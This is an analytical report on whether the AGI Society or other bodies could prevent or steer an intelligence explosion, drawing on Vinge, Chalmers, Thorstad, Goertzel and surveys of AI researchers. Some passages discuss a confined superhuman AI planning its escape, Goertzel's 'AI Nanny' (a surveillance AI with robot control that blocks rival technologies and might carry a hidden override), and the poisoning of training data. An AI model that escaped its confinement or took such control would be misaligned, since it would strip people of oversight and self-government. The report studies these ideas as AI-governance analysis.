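# Whether an AGI Society Could Prevent a Technological Singularity, and Which Institutions Could Coordinate AGI Development

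## The AGI Society, and what counts as a singularity

The Artificial General Intelligence Society, or AGI Society, is a small American nonprofit whose members want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that match human ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including new ones. A technological singularity, in the sense that matters most here, is a process that might follow AGI, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems and soon produce machines far more capable than any person. Since researchers would be needed to start this process, one might ask whether their own association could hold it back.

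### A society for building AGI

The Society grew out of a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006. According to KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006), the organisers, at the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, thought the field was ready to return from "narrow" systems, each specialised for one kind of problem, to work on human-level intelligence. *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Wang, 2007) collected the talks. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, still lead the Society's board.

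The first full conference, AGI-08, took place at the University of Memphis in March 2008, in cooperation with AAAI, the main American learned society for AI. The nineteenth took place in San Francisco in July 2026. The Society was legally established after the conference began, shortly before its first board formed in September 2011, according to the AGI Society's *Governance*. It also publishes the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Wang edits, and has recently added local chapters.

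The AGI Society's *Leadership & Board* lists Goertzel as chair, Wang as vice chair, and Matt Iklé, Marcus Hutter, Kristinn Thórisson and Joscha Bach as directors. Hutter also works at Google DeepMind, so the board has at least one link to a company that trains the most capable models. Goertzel argued for faster and more decentralised development when Shapira interviewed him in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

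According to the AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026), over 1,000 people have attended its conferences since 2008. This gives a rough idea of the Society's size, but a running total of attendees is a poor guide to membership. The four prizes offered for papers in 2026 totaled $3,500.

The AGI Society gives its purpose as promoting the study of AGI and the design of AGI systems, and it makes five commitments:

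- to help people who are developing AGI to cooperate and communicate
- to promote the study of AGI and the design of AGI systems
- to hold conferences and meetings
- to produce publications on AGI research and development
- to spread knowledge and views about AGI by every available means

The last of these could in principle carry warnings as well as enthusiasm. But neither the list nor the terms in the AGI Society's *Membership* give the Society a say over how fast anyone works, what they may build or when they should stop. Anyone interested in AGI can join as a regular member. Senior members elect the board, and a researcher doing any kind of AGI work can become one by presenting a paper at the conference, publishing in the journal, serving on the programme committee, or winning the membership committee's approval.

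More recently, the AGI Society has said its mission is to "navigate society through the transition to AGI", which sounds closer to stewardship. But the activities it lists alongside that mission are still chapters, a conference and a journal, and the wording implies that the transition will happen.

The existing Society's weakness doesn't settle the wider question, because "an AGI society" could also mean any professional body of AGI researchers, including one not yet founded that might have many more members and stricter rules. The phrase could also mean a population of AGIs. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's in-house institute, suggest that AGI may arrive as "societies of agents" whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. Whether such machines would restrain themselves is a different problem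 from whether human institutions could restrain their makers. Here "the AGI Society" means the nonprofit, and "an AGI society" means any association of human researchers in the field.

### AGI and superintelligence

Defining AGI is easier than recognising it. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. It noted that neither man had given a definition or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a prominent benchmark that places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, depending on the software that connected the model to the test.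 The benchmark's makers had cautioned that even a saturated score would not prove AGI.

This matters for controlling AGI, because the parties to an agreement that banned it, or that took effect when it arrived, would first disagree about whether it existed yet.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, defines superintelligence as a system more cognitively capable than large organisations of humans. Both definitions fit the one used in this report, a system far more capable than the most capable humans in nearly every intellectual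 domain.

### Three senses of "singularity"

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in 1983 and made it more widely known in 1993, when he also argued that a singularity was inevitable if it was possible. People have since used the term for several things, which Chalmers sorts by strength.

In the loose sense, a singularity is any period in which technology changes faster and faster, with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The strict version sounds absurd, but it follows from a simple assumption that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, set out in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are themselves AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think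 twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and within those four years the series runs through infinitely many doublings.

Genewein and colleagues call growth of this shape hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. Exponential growth, dx/dt = kx, stays finite at all times. Under hyperbolic growth such as dx/dt = kx², a quantity that starts at x₀ reaches infinity at time 1/(kx₀). Real systems run into limits long before that, and the curve usually flattens into an S.

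Chalmers treats the moderate sense, which lies between the loose and strict ones, as the core meaning of "singularity". In this sense, a singularity is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly design more intelligent successors, whether or not there is also a speed explosion or anything goes to infinity. This is the sense to use when asking about prevention, because it is too late to prevent the rapid and unpredictable technological change that defines the loose sense, and physics already rules out a singularity in the strict sense.

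### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument in 1965. With the step that Chalmers spells out, it runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a better machine than any that humans could design.
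4. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to every machine after that.
6. If each machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

Chalmers turns this into three premises with timescales. There will be AI within centuries. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He kept these timescales loose deliberately, and he had reason to be careful, since Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The argument also assumes that observers can measure intelligence and compare it between systems, which some people deny.

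The most doubtful step in the argument, in both I. J. Good's version and Chalmers's, is the move from "better" to "far better". A sequence can keep rising forever without passing a fixed limit. If the first machine improves on its designers by one unit, the next adds half a unit and the next a quarter, every generation is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches two units. An explosion requires each gain in intelligence to produce a large enough gain in the ability to design. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that progress will be slow, even while computing power grows rapidly, if each further step in capability needs exponentially more of it. They don't claim to know whether this will happen.

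Chalmers qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. Nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to block the research could each be one. An AGI society that prevented a singularity would also be a defeater, and it would work by changing either what researchers want or what they are able to do.

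Part of the cycle is already running. AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation central to training AI models, and have improved the circuits of production chips. Genewein and colleagues also think it plausible that current models are already helping to make better training data for their successors. But they describe the automation of AI research as having "only just begun", and they say that nobody knows where bottlenecks will start to limit progress. They say AI algorithms have become more efficient at a fairly steady exponential rate over the last decade, though the combined growth from algorithms, hardware and investment may be accelerating. The steady rate is some evidence against an explosion already under way, but much weaker evidence about the next few years, because self-reinforcing growth can look unremarkable early on.

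### What a society could try to do, and with what

Preventing a singularity means making sure that one never happens. Delaying it means making it happen later than it otherwise would, and steering it means having it happen under better conditions, for example after researchers have learned how to keep such systems under control. These aims differ greatly in difficulty. Prevention requires stopping everyone capable of causing a singularity, indefinitely. A delay can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails, provided people use the time well. Steering may not require anyone to stop developing AGI, and it is the only one of the three aims that the AGI Society could adopt without working against its own stated purpose.

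A scientific society can pursue any of them in five ways: controlling publication, setting membership rules, giving expert advice, convening meetings, and withdrawing labour.

A society can control publication by refusing dangerous papers at its own journal or conference. This slows the spread of a result only if the author has nowhere else to publish it, and an AI researcher can post a paper online the same day. It also doesn't affect results that a company uses without publishing.

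A professional body's membership rules can stop someone from practising only if the law forbids practising without a licence. Such laws are why the professional bodies for doctors and engineers can end a career by striking someone off. Without such a law, an expelled member loses only the membership. The constitution of the American Physical Society, APS (2022), allows its board to terminate a member for unpaid dues or for other reasons that the board specifies. A physicist who lost membership this way could go on doing physics, and an AI researcher in the same position could go on training models.

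The AGI Society's most visible recent tool has been expert advice. Its assessment of the claims about Astra gave journalists and officials a reading of the evidence from outside the company selling the model, and by the end of November 2026 the Society was inviting visitors to its website to sign up for further evaluations. Such advice can inform a government's decision to slow development, but the government still makes that decision.

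The Society has the most practice at organising meetings. Its 2026 conference brought together people from Google DeepMind, MIT and several rival schools of thought. The organisers put particular emphasis on how advanced systems could be accountable and beneficial, and they also set aside a day for investors. Researchers can work out a common position at a meeting, but attending does not oblige them to follow it.

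Withdrawal of labour, the last of the five, is the only one that acts directly on the work. If enough of the people who can build advanced AI refused to, development would slow regardless of the law. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have multiplied what developers can do with a given amount of computing power by about 3 each year, while better hardware has contributed a factor of about 1.5 and rising investment about 2.5. If a strike by AI researchers ended all progress in algorithms while chip engineers and investors carried on as before, effective computing power would still grow by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5, or 3.75, each year, instead of about 11. That would be a real delay, though well short of a halt, and a strike that complete is hard to imagine. The threat also weakens as automation advances, because a company whose AI systems do more of the research depends less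 on its researchers.

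## Whether a singularity can be prevented at all

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that competition makes a singularity inevitable if it is possible. He reasoned that even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, the work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. On this argument, a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else gets the results first.

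With its steps laid out, the argument is:

1. A singularity is possible.
2. Every advance in automation that leads towards it gives a competitive advantage to whoever makes it.
3. Whoever abstains from such advances will fall behind rivals who don't.
4. So the advances will continue until a singularity happens, even if every government fears it.

If Vinge is right, neither an AGI society of any size nor a treaty could prevent a singularity. But he gave the argument only a paragraph and offered no historical cases, so most of the evidence for and against his premises has to come from other sources.

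He did explain why half-measures wouldn't help. Confining a superhuman machine would fail, in his view, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it has almost ten years to plan its escape for every five minutes that pass outside. Building strict rules into the machine would make it less capable than an unrestricted version, so competition would favour the unrestricted one. He also describes three routes to superhuman intelligence besides AI, which are large computer networks, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. People work on these for ordinary reasons, often without seeing where they might lead, and a ban on AI research wouldn't stop that work. Chalmers gives some grounds for worrying less about these routes. He expects any enhancement that keeps a biological core to run into limits of speed and brain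 architecture, which would make it at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

### Whether there is anything to prevent

Vinge left his first premise open. He wrote that single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the time could be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a human brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the design of better hardware, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

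The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, according to Thorstad (2024), who is nonetheless sceptical of a singularity. *Against the singularity hypothesis* grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

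This is a strong assumption. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years would take 20 years. Fast growth also tends to stop. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

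Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI to slow down too. One is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty drugs approved by the American regulator, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Another is that bottlenecks limit overall speed. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. A third is that physical limits are close, since the best circuits already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, extra computing power may not add much intelligence. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling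 of oil reservoirs.

Given all this, he thinks the people who predict an explosion bear the burden of proof and haven't met it. Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only needs to hold for long enough to produce an explosion. If each generation of AI were 10% more capable than the last, a hundredfold gain would take 49 generations. As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

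Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single observation from the early years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines. Both objections seem right, so the example is weak evidence.

It is less clear that diminishing returns would stop an explosion. Thorstad's own example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep up that pace grew eighteenfold, or roughly 14% with each of the 21 or 22 doublings. If AI systems running on the chips did the research, and twice the computing power meant twice the research effort, the effort available would double each time while the effort required rose by 14%. Each doubling would then take about 57% as long as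 the last. If the first took two years, any number of doublings would fit within five years, even though ideas kept getting harder to find.

The calculation leaves out whatever AI systems couldn't supply for themselves, such as chip factories, electricity and the time that experiments take. These bottlenecks are therefore a more serious obstacle than scarce ideas. The calculation also assumes that research ability grows in proportion to computing power, but the evidence on this depends heavily on the scale used to measure ability. In chess, for example, a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of beating a given opponent. Chalmers concedes that if intelligence explodes on one scale, there will almost certainly be another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't. He suggests looking instead at particular abilities that people care about, such as doing science or creating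 weapons.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author reply to the recent sceptics. They cite evidence from machine learning that makes strong growth plausible, and model the conditions for it mathematically. They also separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. A weaker version might be worrying enough because, even if bottlenecks meant that AI research could become only ten times faster and never approach infinite speed, ten years of progress could arrive in one.

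If Thorstad is right, there is no singularity to prevent, and Vinge's argument fails at its first premise. The practical advice also changes, because slower progress would give people more time to learn and react, and could justify leaving some of the work to later generations who know more. But Thorstad claims only that an explosion is improbable on present evidence, not that it is physically impossible. Chalmers, replying to critics of his original paper, argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

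### What could stop people who are able to build it

If a singularity is possible, Chalmers assumes that someone able to start one will do so, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. He therefore divides his defeaters into motivational and situational ones.

The situational obstacles to a singularity are disasters, such as a global war or a nanotechnology accident, and shortages of resources such as energy and money. The motivational obstacles are unwillingness to do the work and active prevention by legal, financial or military means.

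Chalmers doesn't think that facts about AI can rule out any of these defeaters. Even if someone proved that a certain design would lead to superintelligence, a war could still interrupt its builders, or a government could shut down their laboratory. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but he finds it far from obvious that there will be any, or that active prevention could succeed indefinitely.

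AI systems might themselves prevent a singularity. A system more intelligent than any human might decline to build a successor, either because its designers made it that way or because it concluded that a successor would be against its interests. A single system that strongly valued creating better AI could still lead to a singularity if it came first. If it came later, existing systems might be able to block it.

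Vinge's second and third premises amount to a claim that competition will overcome any reluctance. Chalmers heard a military version of this claim when he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. Their consensus was that the United States government wouldn't try to prevent the creation of human-level or greater AI, even knowing the risks, because trying would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. The discussion is decent evidence of how officers reason when they assume a rival will keep going, but much weaker evidence of what they would recommend if the rival was willing to stop too and could prove it.

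Vinge's argument has a gap. His premises explain why a country wouldn't want to stop alone, but his conclusion is about a world in which every government is afraid. That conclusion also requires that governments be unable to stop together, which he doesn't argue for.

Vinge's argument about the rewards of AI development is also in tension with his claim that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed this claim would see little advantage in being the first to own such a machine. But it would still want every advance short of that point, and it might not know where the point was. The tension therefore weakens the case for racing all the way to superintelligence more than it weakens the case for racing towards it.

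### Technologies that people have given up

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* for relinquishment, or giving up the pursuit of technologies too dangerous to develop. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained relinquishment", which would give up much less.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued that neither Joy's proposal nor Kurzweil's selective bans would work. Like Vinge, he objected to Joy's proposal on the grounds that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely take advantage of this rather than do the same. He was sceptical of Kurzweil's proposal because regulators are slow and unsophisticated, and because advancing technology lets people cause more destruction with less money, education and intelligence. Selective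 bans would therefore become harder to enforce over time.

Kurzweil's version has an advantage over Joy's, because a country that gives up only one dangerous application keeps the benefits of everything else. The difficulty, as Kurzweil acknowledged, is deciding how narrowly to define what is given up. To prevent an intelligence explosion, the obvious thing to give up is AI systems that can design better AI systems. But Chalmers mentions programming ability as a capacity that might amplify itself in this way. Programming is also one of the most commercially valuable things AI systems do, so even a narrow ban would forbid some of what companies most want to build.

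Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, used history to argue for restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She listed valuable technologies that people have slowed or declined to pursue, including human cloning, the genetic modification of people, geoengineering, new recreational drugs, nuclear power, and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. The genetic modification of people is the strongest example against Vinge, because it could make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it, even without explicitly coordinating. A Chinese court imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies. Grace also pointed out that nobody has a good reason to win a race to a technology that is likely to kill the winner.

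These cases refute Vinge's third premise as a general law about technology, but they may be weak evidence about AI. A country that modified its children's genes would wait decades for any competitive benefit, and nuclear power has substitutes. AI systems can bring in revenue within months of their release, and armies want them too. The pressure Vinge described is probably stronger for AI than for anything on Grace's list.

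However, the prospect of a singularity might itself change people's motives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) compares expectations about AI with a bank run. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. A prediction can also defeat itself. People who expect a singularity may organise against it, and if they become powerful enough to redirect the development of AI, it may never happen. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", and it could happen before any technological one.

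Jedlička sees early signs of revolt in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by poisoning their training data, and striking screenwriters' demands for rules on AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, so they may be better at organising than the workers earlier machines displaced. But he accepts that current protests are too small to halt AI, and he leaves the outcome open. Authorities might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger. His best-known precedent is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 but had little lasting effect on the technology.

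Jedlička's argument is a reason to doubt predictions that assume the public will stay passive. But relying on a public backlash to prevent a singularity has the same weakness as Joy's proposal. Jedlička expects reactions to differ between countries, so a backlash that stopped AI development in one country would leave others free to continue.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel, now the chair of the AGI Society, accepted that nobody could halt technological progress by ordinary means. In the same 2011 article he suggested an extraordinary one. People would build a machine of limited superhuman intelligence and give it the job of holding back a full singularity while they worked out how to have a good one. Goertzel's "AI Nanny" would have:

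- general intelligence about as far above the human level as humans are above apes
- connections to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, both online and physical
- control of a huge number of robots, with links to robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars
- a strong inhibition against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence
- instructions to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods
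- an instruction to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand
- an instruction to consider suggestions that it had misinterpreted its goals
- an obligation to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

Goertzel argues for an AI Nanny on the grounds that halting technology is impracticable, while small groups are gaining the power to do great damage and human institutions are losing the ability to watch them. He also claims that a Nanny would be significantly easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to produce a good singularity. He considers a permanent or very long constraint on new technology undesirable, so the Nanny would have to be temporary.

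Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, presents the AI Nanny as one way in which Chalmers's motivational defeaters might come about, and also allows for a Nanny that would prevent a singularity permanently. The decision to build one would be a matter of motivation, but once it was running, it would be a situational defeater for everyone else. Rival developers might still want a singularity but would have no opportunity to start one, so the proposal in effect answers Vinge by eliminating the competition between them.

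The most obvious difficulty is that the Nanny must already have much of the safety that it is meant to give people time to develop. *Nanny AI*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a "Friendly AI", meaning a superintelligence that reliably acts in humanity's interests. A system as far above humans as humans are above apes would also already be close to a superintelligence.

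Goertzel answers part of this. He thinks the hardest problem in Friendly AI is keeping a system's goals intact while it repeatedly rewrites itself, and the Nanny would hardly rewrite itself. But its goals would still have to be right when it was switched on, and he admits that nobody could specify them precisely. His safeguard is to instruct the Nanny to consider that it might have misread its goals, but he admits that it could misread that instruction too. If it did, its instruction to block threatening technologies might lead it to block the tools people needed to repair it. He answers only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the launch.

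Goertzel expected the work to be easier with AI systems whose goals their designers write out explicitly than with systems whose inner workings the designers understand poorly. He bet that advanced AI would be of the first kind. The leading systems today are neural networks that learn their behaviour through training, so by his reasoning the work now looks harder than it did in 2011.

Chalmers objects that at any given level of intelligence, a Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI system. By the time one is finished, somebody else will probably have an ordinary system a level higher, and the Nanny will be obsolete. One breakaway project could make the outcome worse than if nobody had tried. He allows that a worldwide effort with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but doubts that such coordination is feasible. And if the world's governments could coordinate on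 that scale, they might well be able to agree among themselves to stop developing superintelligence. The Nanny's remaining advantage would be that it could keep enforcing their agreement after they had changed their minds.

That also makes the Nanny look like tyranny. Goertzel concedes that installing it would require either one party imposing it on everyone else or more cooperation between powerful governments than exists today. He isn't worried that the machine would become a dictator on its own, because he thinks power corrupts humans but not necessarily other intelligent systems. But its builders could secretly include an override that made it obey only them, which would give them command of its surveillance systems and robots.

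Goertzel gives two reasons why the developers might not build in an override. The first is that anyone who suspected one would probably capture them and torture them for the password, a threat that might deter them but offers little reassurance. He also suggests that an open, international and democratic project would lower the risk. He grants that the idea of a Nanny is odious, and compares it to government, which is also odious but apparently necessary. But people can vote out or overthrow a bad government, whereas a Nanny's designers would be trying to make it impossible to overthrow for up to two centuries.

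### What is left of Vinge's argument

Vinge was wrong to treat a singularity as inevitable if it is possible. His argument also has to assume that rivals can't hold back together, but Grace's examples show that they sometimes do. Still, because of the competition Vinge described, those who hold back on AI will want some assurance that their rivals are doing the same, such as a treaty with inspections. Without it, fear of a singularity can easily become a reason to hurry, as it did at West Point.

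His argument is most convincing over long periods, since prevention, unlike delay, has to hold indefinitely. If worldwide restraint had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 90% chance of lasting a decade, a 37% chance of lasting a century, and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. The actual risk would rise if cheaper computing put the necessary experiments within more people's reach, and fall if governments became better at checking on one another.

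Vinge argued that nobody could prevent a singularity, but he added that "we are the initiators" and that people are free to choose the conditions in which it begins. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where a small push matters a great deal but the right push may be hard to identify. For AI, the researchers who build it and the companies that employ them are best placed to influence those conditions, so a lot depends on whether they want to hold back.

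## Whether AGI researchers want to prevent one

A society for building AGI mostly attracts people who want AGI to exist. The AGI Society writes that intelligence at the human level and beyond "holds unbounded potential to help humans and advance civilization", and it asks for donations on that basis. Its senior members elect the board, so they could change the society's aim if enough of them came to fear a singularity.

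### The people at AGI-09

In March 2009, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, the Society's conference in Washington (*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010). Eleven were at universities, six of them as doctoral students, and most of the rest did research at companies or independent organisations. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be taken for a human, by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal article on the survey, adds that every respondent saw some chance of reaching some of the milestones in the coming decades.

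Respondents also estimated how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass the test came from an open-source project, the American military or a company seeking profit. Their answers varied enormously. Four people put the chance above 60% whoever built the machine. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders, so most thought the builder mattered, which is more a reason to steer AGI development than to prevent it. The comments suggested that hopes of great wealth and health were a core motive for much AGI research. Goertzel and colleagues report no question about whether anyone should build AGI at all, so the survey doesn't show whether the four pessimists wanted the work to stop.

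Most respondents also doubted that even $100 billion a year would speed up progress much. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers. If they had been right, a small society that included those researchers could have delayed the field. But the most capable systems have since come from companies with enormous computing budgets, and few of the people who train those systems need an AGI conference for their work.

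### AI researchers in general

AI Impacts has surveyed the wider field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the last two rounds, it wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 results. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, summarises the 2024 results, which came out in September 2026.

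AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It also asked which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The 2023 figures for pace come from The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*.

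| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | about 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Respondents in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median chance of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Prefer faster progress | about 35% | 34% |
| Prefer the current pace | 27% | 29% |
| Prefer slower progress | about 35% | 34% |
| Prefer much slower progress (part of the row above) | about 5% | 9% |

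The estimates vary widely around the median. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the chance at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

Although the median doubled, the pace people preferred hardly changed. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave extinction or something like it at least a 10% chance, but only 34% preferred slower progress. So at least a sixth of respondents saw a risk of that size and still didn't prefer slower progress. One explanation is that people can expect AI to turn out well overall and still think it might turn out terribly. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

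Critics have questioned who answers these surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader, Katja Grace, replies that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95% of those who started the survey reached the end, and that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the headline figure. But the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. This weakness matters more here, because an AGI society would most need those researchers to withdraw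 their labour.

Researchers are also divided on the singularity itself. AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than humans. It then asked whether AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in 2023 was "even chance". But the median respondent saw a 10% chance of AI vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of machines reaching that level, and a 60% chance within thirty. Someone who expects decades of warning has less reason to want prevention now.

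Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. The group split over whether governments should set "red lines" that developers may not cross, but almost everyone favoured making companies disclose more. If those 25 are typical, an AGI society could probably get its members to support disclosure but would struggle to get them to support a ban.

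Opinion may have changed since 2024. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost 40% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which may be describing the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. The sample was small and the question was worded differently, so this is weak evidence of a change.

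Some researchers have no wish to prevent a singularity because they think the subject distracts from harm AI is already doing. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) attributes this complaint to virtually all critics of the 2023 open letters on AI risk. Those critics might support strict AI regulation, but an AGI society couldn't count on them to support a halt to work on superintelligence.

### Afraid, and still at work

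Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

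Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, though they seem to agree about the danger. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews in which the nonprofit Palisade Research asked twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about whether to stay or leave. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about half. He thinks the companies could stop on their own and that they exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem.

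Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that they aren't representative. But Nanda's answer shows why fear alone wouldn't lead researchers to strike. A safety researcher who leaves gives up whatever influence they had, and the company can carry on without them. Many researchers could reason this way and stay, even if they would all prefer to leave together. An association could help by letting its members commit to leaving on the condition that enough others do too.

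### Goertzel, Sutton and Yampolskiy

Goertzel's 2010 essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, argued against holding back AGI development. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held that AGI would very probably end the human race unless its builders first found a provably safe design. Part of its argument was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to care about people. Goertzel replied that nobody would pick one at random, since engineers would design an AGI and then teach it. He accepted that AGI might destroy humanity but thought nobody had given a rigorous argument that it probably would. He expected people to learn how to make AGI safe by building and studying simple versions, and a halt would prevent that work.

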